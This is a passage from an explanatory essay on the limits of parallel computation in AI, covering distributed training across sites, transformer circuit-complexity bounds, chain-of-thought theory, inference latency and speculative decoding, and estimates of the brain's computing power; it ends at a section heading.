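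The results for larger models are close to those of data parallelism. With eight learners, models with 5 and 9 billion weights did slightly better than data parallelism on text but 2.1 and 0.9 points worse on images. The gap on images disappeared when the model with 5 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens instead of 72 billion. None of the models tested was close to the size of the largest ones.

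### The local steps still run in order

Ordinary data parallelism over several sites does the same calculation as one site with the full batch, apart from rounding, so an engineer who moves a run to 23 sites can expect the same model. DiLoCo is a different algorithm and produces a different model, because each site computes its gradients from different weights. The case for DiLoCo is based on experiments. Charles and colleagues note that the theory behind it is incomplete, because the averaged difference in weights is generally not the gradient of any function.

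DiLoCo reduces how often the sites exchange data, but it does not shorten the chain of steps. If a run has 100,000 gradient steps and the sites exchange data every 30 steps, there are only about 3,300 exchanges. Each site still takes 100,000 steps one after another, and each step has its own delays inside the site.

DiLoCo can reduce the number of steps because it tolerates larger batches. Charles and colleagues fitted a law in which the best batch size grows as the number of copies to the power 0.34. Eight copies could therefore use twice the batch of one and take half as many steps. If the law held at such sizes, the largest possible run would grow fourfold by the formula for the latency wall, which is a modest gain for eight times as many sites.

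### The largest runs over the internet

The best-documented training run over the internet produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens. The run used DiLoCo, with 100 local steps between exchanges, and sent the exchanged data as 8-bit numbers. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data, so they were computing about 84% of the time.

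Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that INTELLECT-1 and the other largest finished runs of this kind had used between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Its figures imply that Grok 4, then the largest known training run, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 800 to 8,000 times as much. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a model with 72 billion weights. Templar's useful speed was $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, about 1/300 of what a leading data centre could sustain.

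Kryś and colleagues write that models trained across distant data centres do worse than others of similar size. The training method may have little to do with this. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as a conventionally trained model with 1.5 billion weights that took a similar amount of arithmetic to train. Small models often train on far more data for their size, so a comparison by size alone puts INTELLECT-1 at a disadvantage.

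Reinforcement learning is better suited to training over the internet, because the machines that write answers only occasionally need the latest weights. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights, and most of the computing went into writing answers. It is less certain that this training helped, because Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model seems to do worse than the original. They can't tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

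Internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years if both rates continued. It doubts that they will, mainly because the number of machines is a tighter limit than bandwidth. It estimates that today's training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the volunteer network Folding@home and the hardware behind Bitcoin, but does not expect them to catch up this decade.

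## Why a language model answers one step at a time

During most of a model's training, the text already exists, so the chips can process every position at once. When the finished model answers a question, it has to produce the text itself. Liu and colleagues compare the two for a model with 96 layers. In training, a passage of 32,768 tokens goes through the model in 96 steps, one per layer. Writing a passage of that length takes 32,768 forward passes of 96 steps each, one after another, for a total of 3,145,728 steps.

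### The fixed depth of a forward pass

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in the text at the same time. A longer question adds positions and arithmetic but no layers, so the 96-layer model goes through 96 stages however long or hard the question is.

Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, need a longer chain of steps for a longer text. The transformer's designers gave up this growing chain, which made training on parallel chips fast. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, suggest that any design that is as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models, a newer alternative, carry a state from token to token, but they update it by a linear rule. Processors can therefore combine the updates in pairs, and Liu and colleagues group these models with transformers.

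Theorists describe computation in a fixed number of stages with the class $\text{TC}^0$, short for constant-depth threshold circuits. A problem is in $\text{TC}^0$ if circuits can solve it using the same number of layers of gates for every input length $n$, and a total number of gates that is at most a fixed power of $n$. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. All the gates except NOT may have any number of inputs.

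A $\text{TC}^0$ circuit can decide whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. For the row 1 0 1 1 0, the first layer has five threshold gates, which test whether the row has at least one, two, three, four or five ones respectively. The first three output 1 and the other two output 0. The second layer tests for exactly one, exactly three and exactly five ones by comparing neighbouring results. The last layer is an OR gate, which outputs 1 because the test for exactly three succeeded. For a row of a million bits, the same design has a million threshold gates in the first layer but still only three layers.

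Real hardware adds numbers in pairs, so a gate with a million inputs would take about 20 rounds. The depth of a real forward pass therefore grows with the length of the text, but only logarithmically.

### What one pass cannot do

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in $\text{TC}^0$ if every number in the transformer has at most about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, which is enough to record a position in the text but far too few to hold the whole text. Earlier work had proved that transformers could compute anything a computer can, but those proofs allowed unlimited precision.

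Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, which is a tighter restriction for long inputs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single pass is then limited to $\text{AC}^0$, the same class without threshold gates. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Rounding makes counting difficult. In a format with 11 significant bits, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a count that goes up by ones stops at 2,048. The proof assumes that the chip adds numbers one after another and rounds each time. Li and colleagues leave open what happens if it adds them in a tree.

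If $\text{TC}^0$ is smaller than P, no transformer can solve a P-complete problem for all input lengths in one pass. One such problem is deciding whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The assumption that $\text{TC}^0$ is smaller than P is safer than the assumption that NC is, because $\text{TC}^0$ is contained in NC. But it is still unproved, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

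A single pass probably also fails on some problems that parallel computers solve quickly. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a million times and asks where each one ends up. Two consecutive shuffles combine into one, so processors can halve the number of shuffles in each round and find the answer in 20 rounds. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the number of shuffles, and most theorists believe that no constant-depth method exists.

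That last limit may not matter much for a large model. A model with 96 layers has more than enough depth for 20 rounds, if training can find weights that carry them out. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies to sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve short cases of a hard problem.

A thousand steps of the cellular automaton Rule 110 are a harder case. A layer could skip ahead several steps by looking up the outcome for every possible pattern of nearby cells, but skipping five steps requires a table of 2,048 patterns and skipping ten requires about two million. Extra width can replace depth here, but the width needed grows exponentially with the number of steps skipped.

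### How a chain of thought adds steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit does not cover a model that reads its own output. A language model does this when it writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token of the reasoning goes back into the first layer, so a result from the last layer of one pass can go through all the layers again in the next. With 96 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence of dependent stages is about 96,000 instead of 96.

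Li and colleagues used this to show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit by writing one token per gate. For the four-gate circuit from the Circuit Value Problem, with inputs 1, 0 and 1, the model writes 0 for the first gate, then 1, 1 and 1 for the others. For each gate, attention fetches its input values from earlier in the text, and the rest of the layer applies AND, OR or NOT. A circuit with a million gates needs a million tokens but no extra layers.

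*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved a similar result for Turing machines. At each step, the transformer writes down what the machine does, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To find out what the machine's current cell contains, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

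How much this helps depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input length $n$. The table assumes numbers with about $\log n$ bits and combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal with those in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\text{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\text{TC}^0$ |
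| About $n$ | Anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input, such as the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A very short chain adds nothing because a parallel computer can try every possible chain at once. If each token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of 20 tokens has about a million possible versions. The computer checks them all and keeps the only one in which every token is what the model would have written. A chain of 1,000 tokens has about $10^{301}$ versions, which is too many to try at once.

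Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that there is no length beyond which extra reasoning stops helping. For any reasonable number of tokens $r$, at least as large as the input length, some problems can be solved with about $r^{1.01}$ tokens but not with any fixed multiple of $r$. Unlike most results about $\text{TC}^0$, this one needs no unproved assumption. But it does not show that the extra computation has to happen in sequence, because extra tokens increase both the work and the span, and the proof compares transformers with the total running time of a Turing machine.

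These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks in three settings. In the first, the models had to answer immediately. In the second, they wrote out the intermediate results before answering. In the third, they were trained to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back, to check whether the extra training information alone explained the benefit of writing them out.

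When combining shuffles of five objects, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote out the intermediate results solved the task well. They also did better than models in the third setting on repeated squaring and the Circuit Value Problem, and the advantage was largest for models with few layers. Adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7 needs little depth, and shallow models could also do this well without a chain of thought if the input was not too long.

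Of these tasks, only the Circuit Value Problem is inherently serial in the sense of being P-complete. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, in parallel. The squaring task used a known prime below 1,000 as its modulus, so anyone can use the shortcut that a time-lock puzzle normally reserves for its setter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their squaring task does not meet the technical conditions for hardness. The experiments therefore show that shallow models learn these tasks much more easily with extra steps, but not that every task requires a long chain of them.

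The content of the tokens matters too. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. Since the dots are known in advance, the model could process them all in one pass, so they add no depth.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues conclude from such results that for many important machine-learning problems, including reasoning, decision-making and simulating physical systems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more sequential steps. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. Researchers usually report a model's computation as a single FLOP count, which does not show how much of it ran in sequence.

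Some of the evidence comes from simulated robots. A network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a humanoid robot better than one with 4 layers of 4,096, even though it has, by a rough count, less than a hundredth as many weights. However, the humanoid was the most complex of the three robots shown, and deeper networks may also be better for reasons unrelated to sequential computation.

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which generate images and sometimes text by starting with random noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps. Under the theorem's conditions, if the network that removes the noise is limited to $\text{TC}^0$, then the whole process is too, even with infinitely many steps run one after another.

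The proof relies on an existing bound on how far the model's output differs from the correct distribution. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $d$ the number of dimensions in which the answers vary, $\varepsilon$ the average error of the network and $c$ a constant. Then

$$\text{difference} \leq c\left(\frac{d\,(\log T)^3}{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\log T}\right)$$

This formula does not include the length of the question. If $d$ stays the same and the network is accurate enough, a fixed number of steps is enough for questions of any length. The whole computation then also has fixed depth, because each step is one pass through a network of fixed depth.

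This is less surprising if we consider a question with only one correct answer. An accurate network must point from any noisy version of that answer towards the answer itself, so it has to compute the answer in the first step. Later steps only make the output cleaner. This fits results that Liu and colleagues cite, in which image quality stopped improving at around 300 steps and a text model scored about the same with 32 steps as with 1,024.

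The theorem does not apply if the space of answers grows with the question, as it may when a diffusion model writes out a long piece of reasoning. It also does not cover a network that performs its intended task poorly. Such a network could in principle carry out any computation over many steps, but it would not be a diffusion model in the usual sense.

The hypothesis has the same limits as the theory of P-completeness. Both rest on the unproved belief that NC differs from P, and neither covers typical cases or approximate answers. Liu and colleagues also call for more measurements of how sequential real tasks are.

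Their argument about school mathematics shows why such measurements are necessary. They represent a word problem as a graph of calculations, some of which need the results of others, and compare evaluating this graph to a P-complete problem. But if the solution uses each intermediate result only once, the graph is an arithmetic expression with brackets, which Brent's method can rearrange to need few sequential steps. Even without rearrangement, ten calculations in a row are a short chain.

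### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer can use 64,000 tokens for one long chain of thought or for 16 attempts of 4,000 tokens each. If the model generates 50 tokens per second per attempt, the long chain takes over 21 minutes. The short attempts take 80 seconds if they all run at the same time.

Liu and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025 that favour longer reasoning over majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several attempts. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model to control how long it reasons and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to olympiads. Longer reasoning consistently did better than voting for the same number of tokens. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found the same on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Longer reasoning kept improving the results until the text exceeded the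 model's context window, while voting levelled off.

These results do not prove that the questions are inherently serial. In a long chain of thought, a model can try one approach, find a mistake and try another, so it can do everything separate attempts do and also use the results of earlier ones. In principle, one long attempt should never be worse than several short ones with the same total number of tokens. In practice it can be, for example if the model keeps building on an early mistake or handles long texts badly.

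Both experiments also compared length with voting, which is a weak way to use parallel attempts. Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. A checker, such as a program that tests code or verifies a formal proof, can pick out a single correct attempt among many failures. The table gives the chance of getting the right answer, assuming that attempts are independent, all wrong attempts give the same answer and the checker makes no mistakes.

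| Attempts | Voting, each attempt right 60% of the time | Voting, each right 40% of the time | Checker, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | Over 99.9% |

If a checker can recognize a correct answer, making many attempts is useful even when each one rarely succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 56% with 16 attempts and 96% with 64. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers will also accept more of them as the number of attempts grows.

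Parallel attempts therefore suit tasks where a short attempt has a fair chance and a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as finding an input that crashes a program. They work poorly for a long calculation whose later steps depend on earlier results. If an attempt is too short for the calculation, the model has to guess the missing part. If that part is 10 bits, about a thousand attempts will usually include a correct guess, but 30 bits require about a billion. Liu and colleagues point out that guessing how a sequence of decisions will unfold involves the same exponential growth.

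Checking a finished chain of thought is much easier to divide among processors than writing it. Given all 1,000 rows of a Rule 110 run, processors can simultaneously check every row against the one before it. A language model can likewise process an existing text in one forward pass.

### How fast a model can write

In ordinary use, the time to generate a long answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the time for one forward pass. For a single user, the chip spends most of each pass reading weights. Its fastest memory is far too small to hold a large model, so the chip has to fetch every weight from main memory again for each token.

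Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB, and runs on an H100, which reads 3.35 TB per second. Reading the weights takes 20.9 milliseconds for each token, so the model can write at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations per token, would take only 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

With tensor parallelism, each of $p$ chips reads only its own slice of every layer, but the chips have to wait for two exchanges per layer. For a model with $M$ bytes of weights and $L$ layers, memory bandwidth $B$ per chip and a delay $a$ for each exchange, the time per token is

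$$t = \frac{M}{pB} + 2La$$

The table assumes 80 layers and 10 microseconds per exchange.

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanges | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | none | 20.9 ms | 48 |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 240 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 520 |

Going from 8 chips to 64 makes the model only slightly more than twice as fast. The 160 exchanges act like the serial part in Amdahl's law and limit the model to 625 tokens per second, however many chips it uses. Faster exchanges would raise this limit. If 64 chips could add up their results in 2.37 microseconds, the average that Shen and colleagues measured on four GB200 chips, the model would write about 1,400 tokens per second.

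These are upper limits for ordinary generation, because the calculation leaves out the time to start each operation and to read the stored data about earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. The calculation also assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only about a twentieth of its weights for each token, so it has much less to read.

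Serving many users at once is much easier than serving one quickly, because the chip can use each weight it reads for many conversations. In the example with one chip, the arithmetic for 100 conversations would take 14 milliseconds, less than the 21 milliseconds needed to read the weights. With enough memory for all the conversations, the chip could write almost 4,800 tokens per second in total, but still no more than 48 per second in any one conversation.

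### Guessing ahead and faster memory

Speculative decoding works because a model can check a text faster than it can write one. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then processes the whole draft in a single forward pass, which gives its own choice at every position. The program keeps the draft up to the first token where the two models disagree and replaces that token with the large model's choice.

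For example, the small model may draft "on the other side" where the large model would have written "on the other hand". The program keeps the first three words and adds "hand". If each word is one token, the large model produces four tokens in one pass instead of four passes. The text is the same as what the large model would have written alone. When a model chooses its tokens partly at random, a more complex rule for accepting drafted tokens keeps the probabilities the same.

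If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a draft of $k$ tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1-q^{k+1}}{1-q}$$

tokens per pass. For $q$ = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, that is 3.4. The small model's time reduces the gain. The table assumes that it needs 5% as long per token as the large model and that checking a draft takes no longer than an ordinary pass.

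| Drafted tokens | Speedup, 80% accepted | Speedup, 60% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Longer drafts eventually waste time, because the model discards every token after the first rejected one. Even if drafting took no time, each pass would yield at most five tokens on average at an 80% acceptance rate, or 2.5 at 60%.

Speculative decoding resembles the method for nonlinear recurrences, which also guesses a sequence, checks all of it at once and keeps the correct beginning. Both work well only when the sequence is predictable. A small model can often guess the end of a common phrase, but it is more often wrong about the result of a difficult calculation. Speculative decoding also helps less on a chip that serves many users, because checking the drafts takes arithmetic capacity that the chip could use for other conversations.

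Faster memory shortens every pass, whether or not the text is predictable. Memory on the chip itself is much faster than main memory but takes up a lot of space. The chip manufacturer Cerebras therefore makes processors from an entire wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Liu and colleagues name the company's CS-3 system as an example of hardware suited to sequential computation.

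Fast memory is not enough by itself. The next table shows the eight-chip example with the memory, the exchanges or both ten times as fast.

| Change | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Memory ten times as fast | 540 |
| Exchanges ten times as fast | 360 |
| Both | 2,400 |

A very large chip can improve both because more of the model fits in its fast memory and its parts can exchange results without an external network.

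### Clock rates and the speed of thought

No useful step of a language model finishes in one tick of a GPU's clock. Ege Erdil makes this point in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* to dispute an inference people sometimes draw from clock rates, that AI systems think millions of times faster than humans. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while the connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times per second.

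On the A100, even a small multiplication of two tables takes 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes around 100 microseconds. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, all done one after another. A forward pass therefore takes at least 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, which limits the model to about 50 tokens per second. Erdil describes this as not far from human reading speed.

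Erdil's argument against comparing clock rates is sound, but his figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that the operator wants to use the chips efficiently, and is not a limit of the hardware. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second at a much higher cost per token. The eight-chip example also reaches several times his figure.

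Even 50 tokens per second is fast compared with human writing. In the discussion below the post, Erdil converts it to about 20 words per second, against perhaps one for a quick typist. He contrasts this with multiplying large numbers, which computers do at least ten billion times as fast as people. A computer's speed advantage over a person therefore depends heavily on the task, and can't be calculated from a single ratio of clock rates. Words per second is an imperfect measure too, since a person may think for a long time before writing one good sentence, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer.

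An engineer who works on AI chips objected in the same discussion that special hardware could come much closer to the clock rate. A manufacturer could build a separate multiplier for each weight in a 175-billion-weight model, so that no weight would have to move. The engineer estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and could run about a million times as fast as the brain.

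Erdil replied that the layers would still have to run in order and that signals take time to cross so much silicon. At roughly 1,000 square millimetres per chip, the engineer's machine would cover about 310 square metres. If each of 100 layers had its own square, about 1.8 metres on a side, light would take about 0.6 microseconds to cross them all in turn. That delay alone would allow more than a million tokens per second, but the arithmetic would add to the time, and nobody has built such a machine.

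## Whether total computing power measures intelligence

People often compare computers with brains by total FLOP/s, reasoning that a machine that does as many operations per second as a brain should be able to match it. The best-known advocates of computing power made weaker claims, which were not all the same.

### What the advocates claimed

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether it would then make sense to dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would wait until year 20 for machines fast enough for human-level AI, while ten researchers with expensive supercomputers would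 have them by year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, and conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Forbes in *Long Live AI* (2005) that a functional equivalent of the brain needs about $10^{16}$ calculations per second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the argument of his book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil put all living human intelligence at $10^{26}$ calculations per second and expected the world to add about that much capacity every year by the early 2030s. He expected each year's new capacity to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence by the mid-2040s, when he predicted a profound transformation of human capability.

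Kurzweil's sum includes machines all over the world, however they are connected. He did not claim that any large enough sum of FLOP/s amounts to a mind, though counting this way comes close to that claim. In his book, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and says the software of intelligence is even more critical. He used almost the same words in Edge's *One Half an Argument*.

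In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. His two examples were search, which a program used to beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997, and learning, which later transformed speech recognition and computer vision. More computing power helped these methods because they could use it, and would not have helped a program that could not.

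In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He was referring mainly to training compute, data and the computation used to run the model. If he is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so a thousandfold increase adds only three times as much as a tenfold increase.

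Moravec and Kurzweil compared speeds, in operations per second, whereas claims about training usually concern the total number of operations over weeks or months. With either measure, computing power could matter in three ways. It could limit how much arithmetic a machine can do, predict which of several similar systems performs better, or be enough by itself for intelligence.

### How researchers estimate the brain's FLOP/s

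In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes $10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain.

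Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain allows only 1,000 per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but his estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

In the exchange with Hanson and other commentators, Anders Sandberg objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, but a lower ratio would mean the figure was too large. Sandberg's own estimate assumed $10^{14}$ connections between groups of neurons, each carrying 100 signals per second, which gives $10^{16}$ instructions per second at one instruction per signal. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can produce one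 large neuron as easily as two small ones.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

| Method | How it works | Carlsmith's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s is plausibly enough |
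| Functional | Take a part of the brain that artificial systems can imitate, and scale up | Weaker evidence, since that part may be unusual |
| Limit | Calculate the most operations that the brain's energy use could allow | The requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit |
| Communication | Use the amount of data that moves around the brain | Possibly informative, but he did not vet the estimates |

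Moravec's retina estimate uses the functional method. A simple mechanistic estimate multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second by the number of operations needed per signal. With $10^{14}$ signals per second and 1 to 100 operations per signal, this gives $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can also perform at most that many operations per second.

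Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He gives a probability of under 10% that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low estimates.

Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Part of this spread arises because researchers asked different questions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's signals would take $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, rising to $10^{22}$ if the simulation included the electrical behaviour of its cells and $10^{25}$ if it included their chemistry. Eric Drexler instead estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks.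 He compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that less than $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough.

### A ceiling on arithmetic

If a program needs $10^{15}$ operations for each second of thought, a machine with a peak of $10^{14}$ FLOP/s will take at least ten seconds to compute one second of thought. This limit is certain, but it applies to that program and not to intelligence in general, since a better program may need far fewer operations.

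A machine with enough FLOP/s for a program may still be unable to run it. Carlsmith assumes that memory and connections are good enough to keep all the arithmetic units busy, so he warns that his figures do not show which actual computers could match a person.

An H100 reaches about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so by Carlsmith's estimate a single chip probably has enough arithmetic. But its memory is far too small to imitate a brain synapse by synapse, which would take 100 terabytes if, as Moravec assumed, each of 100 trillion synapses needs one byte. The table shows how many H100s a machine would need for each purpose, assuming it reads a synapse's value each time a signal crosses, 0.1 to 2 times per second.

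| Requirement | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Reading the synapses' values | 10–200 terabytes per second | 3–60 |
| Storing the synapses' values | 100 terabytes | 1,250 |

The 1,250 chips would have a combined peak of $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, over a thousand times what the arithmetic requires. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich ran into this problem. Storing the synapses in his brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, far more memory than he had, so the program had to recompute the brain's wiring at every time step.

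An AI system doesn't have to copy the brain's synapses, and today's language models have far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. But even for these models, a higher peak speed does not raise every limit. The limit on efficient training runs is lower for the H100 than for the slower A100.

### Counting signals instead of operations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with computers by how much information they move internally. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the unit used in a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The computer stores a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges. It then starts at one point and follows the edges until it has found every point it can reach. The next point may be stored anywhere in the machine, so the result depends mainly on how fast data can move.

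AI Impacts chose this measure partly because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, which makes operations harder to count than signals between neurons. Communication also seems important in the brain. The group estimates that it uses at least 10% of the brain's energy.

A brain can't take the test, but it is a network too, and each signal that crosses a synapse resembles one step along a link. AI Impacts therefore multiplied the number of synapses by the average number of signals per second:

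$$(1.8 \text{ to } 3.2) \times 10^{14} \;\times\; (0.1 \text{ to } 2) \;=\; (0.18 \text{ to } 6.4) \times 10^{14} \text{ TEPS}$$

The American supercomputer Sequoia held the record in November 2014, at $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ TEPS. The brain was therefore between about as fast as Sequoia and almost 30 times as fast. Communication at the brain's rate cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour at the time. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, expected the price to fall to $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years. She added that if hardware of this kind were enough for human-level AI, such AI would then be replacing well-paid people.

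Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of signals. Grace explains that it was too hard to find out how often synapses carry signals, so the estimate uses how often neurons fire. The two rates differ if neurons with many synapses fire more or less often than others. AI Impacts also left out communication inside neurons and assumed that a signal carries no more information than a step along a link. The brain also has far more connections, with 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron compared with about 32 links per point in the test.

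The test also depends much more on how much data the processors can exchange than on how long each message takes. Sequoia's largest test network had about 35 trillion links, which take 1.5 seconds to search at the record rate. With 32 links per point, a search can reach almost the whole network in roughly ten rounds, so each round can take over a tenth of a second. Neurons can respond to each other within milliseconds. A computer could therefore match the brain's TEPS and still be too slow to simulate the brain in real time.

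AI Impacts also converted its estimate into FLOP/s, using the typical ratio among eight supercomputers of 1.9 billion TEPS to a trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain would do about $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. The group did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio. The ratio may not even hold for other supercomputers, since large machines differ tenfold in the share of peak speed they reach on the HPCG test.

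### Folding@home

Folding@home is a network of volunteers' computers that simulates how proteins move. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, more than the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers at the time. This is over 2,400 times the $10^{15}$ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, but the network only simulated proteins. A high total of FLOP/s is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

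Folding@home was running the wrong program for intelligence, and neither Moravec nor Kurzweil thought that hardware was enough without software. But the network's slow connections would also have held back the right program. Folding@home could use so many computers because each one worked on its own piece of a simulation and sent the result back to a server.

Suppose the volunteers had run the 80-layer language model from the earlier examples, which has 70 GB of weights, and a message between two homes took 50 milliseconds. If they had split every layer among their computers, the 160 exchanges for each token would have taken eight seconds. A pipeline of nine computers with 8 GB each could have written about two tokens per second. The rest of the network could have run more copies of the model, but could not have produced any single answer much sooner.

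In 1992, Moravec tried to run a robot-mapping program on a CM-2, a machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but communication delays held the program to about 40 million instructions per second, compared with the 20 million his desktop computer could run.

Over a longer period, a network like Folding@home might produce a capable model. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at the network's peak speed would total about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. This assumes that every computer spends all its time on useful arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the total would be $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the computers would still need a method such as DiLoCo to cope with slow connections.

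### How well training compute predicts performance

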